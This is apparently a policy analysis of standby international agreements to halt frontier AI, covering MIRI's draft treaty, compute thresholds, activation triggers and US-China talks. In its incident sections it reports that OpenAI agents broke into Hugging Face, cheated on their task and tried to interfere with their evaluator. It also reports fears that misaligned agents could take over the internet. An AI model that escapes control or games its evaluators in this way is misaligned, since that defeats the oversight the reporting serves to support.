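If the council cannot act, Article XII allows states to take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The other parties promise not to treat such an attack as aggression. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to sign this in peacetime. MIRI accepts in its commentary that an agreement could leave the threat of force unstated, as many treaties do, but argues that stating it explicitly would deter violations and make abuse less likely.

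Much of the remaining work is technical. The draft has bracketed notes where an annex still has to define AI chips, list the equipment used to make them, or explain how to monitor a training run. It also has at least one mistake. Article III lists the parts of the agreement that the technical body may propose to update but omits the research restrictions, even though the director-general's emergency powers cover them. Officials could correct such problems in an afternoon now, but in a crisis a government could use them as a reason to delay.

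### Chatham House's three requirements

Wilkinson and colleagues set three requirements for an "off-the-shelf" agreement, meaning one that governments can prepare early and bring out in an emergency:

- **A fixed core.** States agree on the scope, the main duties, the wording, and how to carry the agreement out. They also agree in general terms on how to manage compliance.
- **Room for tailoring.** The agreement is modular, so that governments can choose the parts that fit the crisis and adjust them later.
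- **Existing enforcement.** Governments are ready to use bodies that already exist to carry out and monitor the agreement, with or without new ones.

MIRI's draft largely meets the first requirement, apart from the unfinished annexes. It is less modular, because its main parts depend on each other and governments could not safely adopt one and drop the others. Nobody can check a limit on training without knowing where the chips are, and the limit soon loses its effect if researchers keep finding ways to train with less computation. Governments could still tailor the exemptions, since the technical body may allow larger training runs for purposes such as self-driving cars and medicine. It may also use less intrusive monitoring at military data centres.

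The third requirement is the hardest to meet, since no international body inspects AI data centres. MIRI's draft proposes a new technical body, which would need staff, equipment and secure ways to handle secrets. The draft partly compensates by relying on national intelligence agencies, which already look for hidden facilities, and by having the United States and China each run a separate verification effort.

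The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also offers a precedent for a permanent government presence inside private facilities, since it keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. But those inspectors specialise in reactors, and a data centre would need people who can tell whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one. A standby agreement could solve this by setting up the technical body when states ratify, so that it already exists when the agreement is activated.

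### How a compute threshold goes out of date

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones need neither. Further training of models that existed before the agreement has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. MIRI set the main limit slightly below what developers were using for strong models in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

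MIRI bases its estimate of how fast a fixed limit loosens on a 2024 finding by Ho and colleagues, who estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If *C* is the limit and *g* is the factor by which efficiency grows each year, then after *t* years a run at the limit matches what would have taken *C* × *g*ᵗ at the start. To keep the permitted capability constant, the parties would have to lower the limit to *C* ÷ *g*ᵗ.

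The table shows the results for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and a threefold gain each year. The last column uses MIRI's estimate that sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen is the largest number that anyone could keep together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Years after the limit is set | A run at 10²⁴ matches what once took | Limit that keeps capability constant | Time for 16 H100s to reach that limit |
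|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

After two years, a company could legally train a model that would have needed nine times as much computation two years earlier. After four years, a small unmonitored cluster could, in nine days, train a model that the treaty originally banned. The parties would therefore have to lower both the compute threshold and the permitted cluster size. MIRI points out that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubts that anyone could monitor them or that it would be right to try.

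The estimate is based on language models released up to 2023, and the true rate may now be higher than three. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. If the gains were tenfold each year, a run at 10²⁴ would match one of 10²⁶ after two years. A treaty that restricted research might slow the gains, though.

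Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years of average progress. A similar jump could come without warning while an agreement is on standby for five years.

Negotiators would therefore need at least two updating rules. One could be a schedule for steady progress, for example cutting the limit by two thirds every year unless the parties agreed otherwise. The cuts would take effect without a vote, and the parties could agree to relax the limit if progress was slower than expected. The technical body could check the schedule against evidence, because Article XIII lets it test models trained within the permitted range.

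Someone must be able to respond immediately to sudden jumps. MIRI's draft gives the director-general the same thirty-day emergency power that the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft gives the agency head, but either the United States or China can veto keeping a change for longer. If one of them benefited from the looser limit, it would only have to wait a month and then veto the tighter one.

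This incentive would disappear if, by default, a tightened limit stayed in place until both countries agreed to lift it. That would give one official great power over a valuable industry, so governments would probably insist on a maximum size for each change. They could still settle the procedure now without knowing what the right limit will be in three years.

The specific numbers belong in an annex. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves comparable detail to the IAEA, according to the notes to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the earlier text from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft includes best guesses at the numbers in its main text only to make the proposal feel more concrete.

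### Chip registers and restricted research

A chip register goes out of date as owners buy, sell and move hardware. Under the draft, each country's register would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster larger than sixteen H100s or their equivalent. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before any transfer.

During standby, governments could start by registering the biggest sites. MIRI expects that data centres with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably would be too. It is unsure about sites with 1,000, and thinks clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Its commentary describes a staged version in which countries would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. Staging gives governments more time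 to hide chips. This is a particular danger during a long standby, when a country might keep some hardware off the register as insurance against a future halt.

Definitions of restricted research would need even more frequent updating. Article VIII covers four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI
- ways to train across many scattered sites or evade the limits
- advances in making AI chips
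- designs for faster or more efficient chips

The technical body would classify each restricted activity as either banned or controlled (allowed under monitoring). It would also keep a list of approved methods for training runs above 10²² FLOP. Governments could agree on the broad categories now. A precise list would be harder to agree on, since it would cover much of the ordinary work of companies such as Nvidia, and parts of it would be obsolete by the time anyone needed it.

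One of the draft's assumptions is already out of date. To check the research ban, MIRI would have officials interview researchers and monitor where they work, which it thought feasible because the leading AI companies employed only about 5,000 technical staff. It also judged that, as of August 2025, existing AI models did not obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer through their own work. Once AI systems do a large share of the research, inspectors will learn less from interviews and will also need to know what the existing models are doing.

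### Terms that depend on the crisis

The draft allows companies to keep running their existing models. It bans only large amounts of further training, partly because many developers have published their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and nobody can recall the copies. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above the 10²⁴ limit.

This would suit a crisis in which the danger comes from the next generation of models. It would have done little about the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, because the OpenAI models involved already existed. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of AI agents, if similarly misaligned, could take over much of the internet. Governments would have to shut down running systems to stop such agents. MIRI accepts that once a model can cause a catastrophe or largely automate AI research, controls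 must cover its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive monitoring.

Negotiators do not know which kind of crisis to expect, but they could write several levels of restriction in advance and leave the choice among them until activation. For example:

1. a ban on particular uses, such as AI cyberattacks on power grids
2. limits on using AI systems to develop their successors
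3. a halt to all training above the compute threshold
4. a halt that also covers running some existing models

The lower levels would be easier for governments to accept but in some ways harder to verify. To enforce the first level, inspectors would have to work out what a running model was being asked to do. A complete shutdown is much simpler to confirm. Article VII relies on this. If the technical body cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, their owner has to switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off.

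Amodei's plan also has steps, but they are defined by who has to cooperate, and all of them stop short of a halt. An AI company can take the first step alone by giving outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic has committed to do. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, though some of that cooperation is legally difficult without government support. In the third, democratic countries would coordinate with authoritarian governments, where verifying compliance is a serious obstacle. Amodei expected some steps to be much harder than others but did not think they had to happen strictly in order.

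Two months later, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation should include "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, which resembles the second level above. In the same essay, Amodei argued that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

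An agreement that included lower levels might therefore attract governments and companies that would reject one offering only a full halt. But in a crisis that required the third level, a reluctant government could agree to activate only the first and announce that it had acted.

Compensation also depends on the circumstances, and the draft has no article on it. MIRI's commentary mentions that the US government could take chips for public use if it paid their owners, as the Constitution requires. The draft does not require governments to take chips, since companies would keep them and could use them for permitted work. The companies' largest loss would probably be the expected income from models they could no longer build, and its value could change by billions of dollars within days of an AI disaster. Governments could at least agree now on how to calculate and handle compensation. Each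 might agree to handle its own companies' claims, using values from a date before the crisis, so that rival states would not have to bargain over company accounts during an emergency.

### How long a halt lasts and how states leave it

The draft agreement has no end date. MIRI suggests possible conditions for ending the halt, including strong controls on misuse and a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems. These conditions appear only in the commentary, so the treaty would bind countries without specifying what would have to happen for the halt to end.

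*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys earlier treaties on arms and the environment and finds none that specified how to recognise that its purpose had been achieved and the treaty could end. The treaties mostly covered the case of a country that wants to leave early.

Finke separates a relaxation condition, which allows a higher compute limit, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. A good condition should track the real danger, be easy to verify, leave countries enough control over their own affairs, and have worked before. These aims conflict. For example, a fixed end date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it does not depend on whether AI has become safer. AI companies could also spend the final months preparing to restart at full speed.

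Other options would track safety more closely but are harder to apply. States could ask a council of experts whether the danger had fallen far enough, though governments might not accept its judgement on something so important. They could also wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause an incident. States would also learn little from a quiet period under strict limits about what would happen without those limits.

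Finke proposes agreeing on the process first and the conditions for relaxing the limits later. The limits would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. These would have to cover AI systems escaping control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

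The five years give governments time to learn, but the expiry date favors whichever country wants to resume first, since the halt ends if that country refuses both the conditions and an extension. MIRI's draft favors a country that wants to continue the halt, because its refusal keeps the limits in place. Negotiators would have to choose between these defaults in advance.

Finke assumes that the limits apply from the beginning. In a standby agreement, the five years should start at activation, or the agreement might expire before anyone used it. The standby period would need its own term, perhaps with regular renewals.

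Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members should be free to resume work before that country catches up. The fastest gigawatt-scale data centre then planned would take twelve months to build, but a developer had completed one frontier facility in about four months. If the rival site were built that quickly, a member that gave notice when construction began could resume work at about the time the site opened.

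Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that the political scientists Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied. Finke acknowledges that the figure assumes members cannot reliably predict or prevent such a build-up, and that construction does not become faster. A member would also have to notice the building work on the first day, which is optimistic.

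The result also depends on the compute limit. Finke assumes a limit of roughly what one American data centre contributes to training a frontier model, and MIRI's limit is far lower. If sixteen H100s need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, 10,000 of them working equally efficiently would need little more than a day. An outside country that already had such a cluster would not have to build anything, so four months' notice would not protect members from it. MIRI deals with outsiders through export controls and, if those fail, protective actions.

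MIRI's draft requires a country to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing and to give up its large chip clusters during that time, in order to protect the remaining members. A short notice period would mainly benefit the departing country. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, because countries have made controversial use of such clauses. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under general treaty law, a country usually cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. But governments might refuse to sign an agreement they could not leave.

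A compromise could make withdrawal harder once the halt has begun. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires twelve months' notice to withdraw, and a country at war when that period ends remains bound until the war is over. A halt agreement could similarly let countries withdraw on four months' notice during standby, but require a year's notice after activation, with inspections during that year.

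### Bargaining before anyone knows who will lead

Political scientists have given reasons why negotiating early could be easier and why it could be harder. Oran Young argued in the late 1980s that states agree more easily behind a "veil of uncertainty". A government that cannot predict how a rule will affect it has reason to choose one that is fair to everybody, since it may end up in the weaker position. James Fearon pointed out in 1998 that a long-lasting agreement can be harder to conclude, because countries will live with its terms for many years and each has more to gain by holding out for a better version. Once they have agreed, however, a long-lasting agreement is easier to enforce, because a country that cheats gives up more years of cooperation.

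Young's argument fits the procedural terms well. The United States and China could each end up requesting an inspection or undergoing one, so both have reason to want fair deadlines and quotas. The argument fits the treatment of existing models less well. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so both governments know who would benefit if a halt began today, but neither can be sure who would benefit if it began in three years. Young's argument therefore applies better to an agreement that may lie unused for a while than to one that starts immediately.

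Fearon's argument is most worrying for a halt that might last decades, because such a halt could preserve one country's lead throughout. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. A five-year limit would lower the stakes and might make agreement easier. But it would also weaken enforcement towards the end, when a country that cheated would have little future cooperation to lose.

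Without the pressure of a crisis, negotiators might also leave the hardest terms until last and never finish them. They could reduce this risk by agreeing on an interim default. On activation, for example, all training above the threshold would stop for ninety days, existing models could keep running unless they were the source of the danger, and each government would handle claims from its own companies. The two countries could negotiate the scope and length of a longer halt while training was stopped.

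## What would activate the agreement, and who would decide?

A workable rule would probably let either the United States or China start a short freeze alone, but require both to agree before it became a full halt. Governments can dispute almost any measurement or incident, and companies can manipulate many of them, so neither measurements nor incidents are a safe basis for a halt lasting months. But if every government has to agree first, the one whose companies are ahead can refuse.

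An automatic trigger starts the halt as soon as a specified event occurs, while a permissive trigger only allows the parties to decide whether to start it. Even with an automatic trigger, someone has to establish that the event has happened. Chatham House recommends automatic activation for national emergency powers over AI, but accepts that whether governments use a prepared international agreement would still depend on political will at the time.

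### A measured level of compute or capability

The parties could agree that a halt begins when anyone starts a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors can estimate the size of a run from the number of chips and how long they were used. But Scholefield and colleagues found that researchers disagree about what to count. Some would include only a model's initial training, while others would add later training and the computation the model uses to answer questions. A developer could stay under the limit by shifting computation to whatever did not count.

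A compute trigger could also activate the agreement over a harmless system, such as a huge weather model, or miss a dangerous one that a more efficient developer trained below the threshold. Misses would be more likely if the threshold was out of date.

Tests of what a model can do measure the danger more directly but are less reliable. Small changes to a prompt's wording can noticeably change a model's score. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. It might answer hard biology questions and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests starting from the evidence that would persuade policymakers to act, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with AI help.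 The results would be harder to dispute, but the trial could take months, too long for an alarm.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes acting on earlier signs. Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, would have the two countries agree in advance on warning indicators. They could include:

- rapid growth in how much AI research AI systems do by themselves
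- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual jumps in the use of computing power

If the indicators showed progress toward a dangerous capability outpacing progress on safeguards against it, developers would have to slow or pause specified work before AI systems reached that capability.

Early indicators allow more time to respond but produce more false alarms. Some of Wagman's indicators had arguably appeared by the time the article came out in September 2026. Claude models were already writing most of Anthropic's code, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. Negotiators would therefore have to set the limits above the current level, and each government would want them high enough to spare its own companies.

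### A reported incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how an incident trigger might be disputed. Suppose the United States and China had already agreed to halt if an AI system escaped its developer's control. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, asked experts whether OpenAI's agent had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said it had not, because it had done what it was asked and cheated along the way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted, because the agent had gone far beyond what OpenAI intended even if it had no malicious goals. They largely agreed on the facts but differed over whether the word applied, so a government that wanted to avoid a halt could have found a respectable expert to support it.

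Outsiders also lacked the information to judge how the failure had happened. OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26, about five weeks after the first reports. METR, which evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff members and a contractor from another research group wrote it. If the trigger had required independent findings, the halt would have had to wait until August 26.

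If an AI incident could activate the agreement, companies would have a reason to stay quiet about one, since reporting it could shut down their own work. They could describe a loss of control as an ordinary security breach, and a government could keep an accident at a military laboratory secret. Hackers working for a country that had fallen behind could also fake an incident by making their own attack look like the work of a runaway AI system. With a channel for reporting incidents to each other, governments would get the news sooner but would still have to establish what had happened.

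Scholefield and colleagues want mandatory incident reports, because the public and policymakers may act only after they see concrete harm. An incident would probably work better as a trigger that allows governments to activate the agreement without requiring them to, since they could then examine the evidence before deciding on a long halt.

### An expert finding: the Conditional AI Safety Treaty

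The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, would rely on national AI safety institutes to set and revise the compute threshold and decide how to calculate it. The institutes could add other measures, since compute is an imperfect guide to risk.

The institutes or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit how well the developer protects its models and data, how it handles risk and whether its staff take safety seriously. The institutes could also ask for a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that risks stay below a set level. Scholefield and colleagues mention nuclear power, where the US regulator aims to keep the risk of reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for an AI model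 with much confidence.

The treaty's members would have to make sure that a developer paused work on a model if the institutes found that it posed an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or deliberate misuse. The treaty would ideally cover military models too. Unlike some rival proposals, it has no exemption for an international laboratory.

The pause would apply only to the model that failed its audit, so other companies could carry on. To turn this into a standby halt, negotiators would need a further rule, such as one allowing the parties to stop all training above the threshold after findings against models from two different companies.

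The proposal is also unclear about what happens when tests are inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the pause follows a finding that the model does pose such a risk. With current tests, the institutes might often be unable to show either, and the UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The treaty might stop most frontier training as soon as it took effect if inconclusive results triggered a pause, and might rarely stop anything if they did not.

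Governments would also dispute whose experts to believe. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. An institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, so each side would have to accept the other's results. The United States and China would probably each give little weight to the other's finding that its own model was safe. A government could also influence its institute's findings by choosing the director or cutting the budget.

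### A political decision: the EU's refugee law

The agreement could leave the decision to governments without defining a measurable event. For example, the American and Chinese leaders might agree to halt after their intelligence agencies warned that a company was about to fully automate AI research. This approach could cover dangers that nobody had foreseen. But a leader might activate the halt to hurt a rival, deny that the evidence was strong enough, or demand a trade concession in return for agreeing.

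The European Union has had a dormant law with a similarly open trigger, the Temporary Protection Directive of 2001. It lets member states give a large group of refugees the right to live and work in the EU without first deciding each person's asylum claim. The directive applies to a "mass influx" of displaced people, for which the drafters deliberately set no minimum number, according to an analysis from ASILE, a research project on asylum. The European Commission has to propose activating the directive, and the Council, which represents the member governments, has to approve the proposal. ICMPD's *The war in Ukraine and the renaissance of temporary protection* gives the required majority as at least 15 states with 65% of the EU's population.

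The directive went unused for more than twenty years. In 2011, after uprisings in North Africa, ministers refused requests from Italy and Malta to activate it, saying its conditions were not met. It also went unused in 2015, when nearly a million refugees and migrants reached Europe by sea. Trauner and Valodskaite (2022) attribute much of this to the voting rule, because each crisis seriously affected only a few countries and the rest had little reason to vote for activation. In 2020 the Commission proposed repealing the law.

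Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Three days later, EU ministers expressed broad support for activating the directive. According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2022), the Commission made its proposal on March 2, ministers reached a political agreement on March 3, and the decision was ready for adoption on March 4. It took effect that day, eight days after the invasion. By October, about 4.4 million people had registered for protection.

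Ineli Ciger (2022), in *Reasons for the Activation of the Temporary Protection Directive in 2022*, reconsidered six explanations for why the directive had gone unused for so long, including its vague trigger, its complicated procedure and the difficulty of winning a majority. None of these problems delayed the Council in 2022, even though most of the refugees had at first gone to just four countries. Ineli Ciger concludes that governments had previously lacked the political will, and that they found it in 2022 partly because the refugees were white Christian Europeans and partly because the EU had a direct interest in opposing Russia.

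A law can lie dormant for two decades and still work quickly, but Italy and Malta got no help from this one when they asked for it. A clearer definition would have made refusal harder to justify, though it might not have changed the vote. Evidence of a dangerous AI system may also be much easier to doubt than a million people crossing a border in less than two weeks.

### Should one state be enough?

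For any kind of trigger, the parties must decide how many of them have to accept that it has been met. Suppose the United States and China review the evidence separately, and their errors are independent. Each has a 70% chance of detecting a real danger and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when there is no danger. These figures are only illustrative.

If either state can activate the halt, the two miss a danger only when both fail to detect it. The chance of a halt when a danger exists is then 1 − 0.3², or 0.91, and the chance of a false halt is 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975. If both must agree, these chances fall to 0.7², or 0.49, and 0.05², or 0.0025. The last column below shows the chance of at least one false halt during a year of quarterly reviews in which no danger exists.

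| Who can activate | Halt when the danger is real | False halt, one review | False halt within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either state | 0.91 | 0.0975 | 0.34 |
| One named state | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Both together | 0.49 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

The better rule depends on how common real dangers are and how the harm of missing one compares with the harm of a false halt. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 reviews involve a real danger. Letting either state activate the agreement, instead of requiring both, would catch 42 more dangers and cause about 86 more false halts. The either-state rule would be better if missing a danger was more than about twice as bad as a false halt. If only 10 of the 1,000 reviews involved a real danger, missing one would have to be more than 22 times as bad. Someone who thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction would easily accept either ratio, but a government that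 mainly fears losing its lead might not.

The two governments' judgments would probably not be independent, because both would often rely on the same company report or the same tests. Both could miss a danger because of a flawed test, or raise a false alarm because of forged evidence. If they always reached the same conclusion, every rule in the table would give 0.70 and 0.05, so the choice of rule would not matter. They would also have unequal access, since American officials could learn far more about a model in California than about one in Beijing.

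The voting rule would change how governments behave. If either government could activate the agreement alone, the one that was behind might call a halt to catch up, so false alarms could be more frequent than the table suggests. If both had to agree, the one that was ahead could recognise the danger and still refuse. Giving more states a veto would make refusal more likely, as has happened with the test ban treaty, which cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it.

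### The Iran snapback: activation without a veto

Another approach lets one party start the process and requires a vote to stop it. The Security Council used this method for its sanctions on Iran, which it lifted under the 2015 deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme. Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions, so the deal included a "snapback", which Just Security describes as a veto-proof way to restore the old ones.

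Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) explains that any country taking part in the Iran nuclear deal, other than Iran, could notify the UN Security Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. Sanctions then returned automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Sedehi's *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) calls this mechanism a reverse veto because any permanent member could veto that resolution.

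In August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, the United States tried to use the deal's provision for restoring UN sanctions. In a legal argument circulated by the United Nations (2020), it claimed that the Security Council's resolution gave it a fixed right to do so. Most other Council members dismissed the attempt because they thought the United States was no longer a participant. An AI agreement would need to define who may activate it and whether a state loses that right by breaking the terms.

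France, Germany and the United Kingdom activated the snapback on August 28, 2025, citing, among other things, a stock of enriched uranium more than 40 times the agreed limit. On September 19, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes in favour and nine against, so no veto was needed. Russia and China's proposal for a six-month extension failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on September 27.

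The European governments did not act early, even though the snapback was veto-proof. Iran had begun breaking the limits in 2019, and the governments' eventual timing depended a good deal on two dates in October 2025. Russia would take over the Council's presidency at the start of the month, and the right to use the snapback would expire on October 18. A standby agreement with an expiry date could create similar pressure to activate it before it expired.

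Russia and China called the activation invalid. They argued that the European governments had skipped the deal's dispute procedure, which could take 35 days, and could not invoke the deal after failing to keep their own commitments under it. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification to the Council. Sedehi points out that the Europeans had earlier used the same argument about the dispute procedure against Iran. Both sides could make a case because the rules were in two documents, only one of which described the preliminary steps in detail. A halt agreement should set out a single activation procedure in one text.

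Opponents of the snapback have since used their power to hinder its enforcement by the UN. The sanctions committee works by consensus, so Russia and China can block its decisions. The Council could not agree on whom to appoint to the expert panel meant to monitor violations. Nichols (2026) reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the two countries vetoed an extension of the monitoring mandate on September 17, 2026, although eleven members voted for it.

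For an AI halt, the parties should therefore appoint inspectors before activation and make sure no single government can stop their work. Even then, a reverse veto would be less effective than it was against Iran. Western governments could apply sanctions without Russian or Chinese help, but only the Chinese government could readily order Chinese developers to stop. An activation that Beijing rejected might legally bind China while Chinese companies kept training AI models.

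### Rushing before the halt begins

A 30-day wait like the snapback's would be dangerous in an agreement to halt AI. At the efficiency MIRI assumed for its model treaty, a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about twelve days. In thirty days it would perform around 85 times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3.

A company that expected a halt would have good reason to devote all its chips to its most advanced model. It could also move hardware, send copies of the model abroad or publish the weights. Nuclear powers have behaved similarly. The United States carried out 37 nuclear tests in the seven weeks before its testing moratorium began on October 31, 1958. AI developers might begin such preparations even before the formal notice if they could see that a trigger was close to being met.

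An interim freeze would remove most of the waiting time. As soon as either state gave notice, both governments would order their developers to save their progress and stop all training above the threshold. Developers would have to leave their chips and model weights where they were. Officials would need to prepare the orders in advance, since even a day's warning would let companies copy files.

The freeze could last fourteen days while experts from both countries examined the evidence. Under the figures used above, with quarterly reviews and no real danger, letting either state start a freeze would produce about two false freezes every five years. Developers would lose an average of five or six days of training a year, far less than they would lose in a mistaken halt lasting months. To discourage abuse, the agreement could limit each state to starting one freeze a year without the other's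 consent.

Deciding what happens on day fifteen is difficult. If the freeze ended unless both states confirmed the halt, the leading country could wait two weeks and resume. If it continued until both agreed to lift it, either could stop the other's AI industry indefinitely. As a compromise, either state alone could extend the freeze once, for another fourteen days, if the agreement's technical body found credible evidence of danger. The leading country could still refuse a longer halt after that, but both governments would have seen the evidence by then.

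The agreement could also reduce the benefit of rushing by applying its limits retroactively. The EU's 2022 decision took effect on March 4 but covered people displaced from Ukraine on or after February 24, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)91*. A halt could similarly cover any training since the date of the notice, or since an earlier date when the danger became known. Developers would have to delete or lock away whatever they had trained in the meantime. Companies would need to know this rule in advance, both for fairness and because a penalty announced afterwards could not deter them. Deleting a model would still not erase what its developers had learned from training it.

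## Which hotlines and standing talks exist for an AI crisis?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. By early December neither government had announced that the channel was working, and the talks had no mandate to negotiate a halt. The two presidents can also call each other, and their armed forces have their own lines, but Chinese officials have left American calls unanswered in past crises.

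One kind of hotline, the notification line, carries facts between offices staffed day and night, including warnings that a model has escaped its developer's control. Another, the leaders' line, lets two presidents ask about each other's intentions and make promises. Neither can replace a negotiating forum, where officials agree on a text and keep it up to date.

| | Notification line | Leaders' line | Negotiating forum |
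|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Duty officers | Presidents and prime ministers | Delegations with lawyers and technical experts |
| Usual pace | Minutes to hours | Hours | Months to years |
| Use in a standby halt | Report an incident, give notice of a freeze | Confirm or refuse activation | Draft the text, update its limits |
| Cold War model | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1988 | Moscow-Washington hotline, 1963 | Standing Consultative Commission, 1972 |
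| US-China version for AI, December 2026 | Agreed in September, not known to be working | A general line between the presidents, dating from 1998 | None, though the AI dialogue could grow into one |

### From Geneva to the Beijing summit

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* calls it a "setting up the table" meeting. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The delegations issued no joint statement and agreed on no projects. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should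 keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* mainly blames the staffing. Generalist diplomats and security officials had run the talks, and no institution with both technical knowledge and authority over frontier models had a stake in continuing them. Staffing may be part of the reason, but a simpler explanation is that the new administration was not very interested. Geopolitechs calls it "relatively lukewarm" about restarting the talks and notes that the two governments were dealing mostly with chip exports.

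Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on May 19 that the two presidents had agreed on talks between their governments. The White House made no matching announcement at the time. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

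### What the two governments agreed in September

Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, their countries' lead trade negotiators, met in New York on September 20 to discuss trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry later called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

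Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The White House published its summary of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the last night, and the Chinese State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
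|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Whether they exist yet | The countries "established" them | The two sides agree on establishing them |
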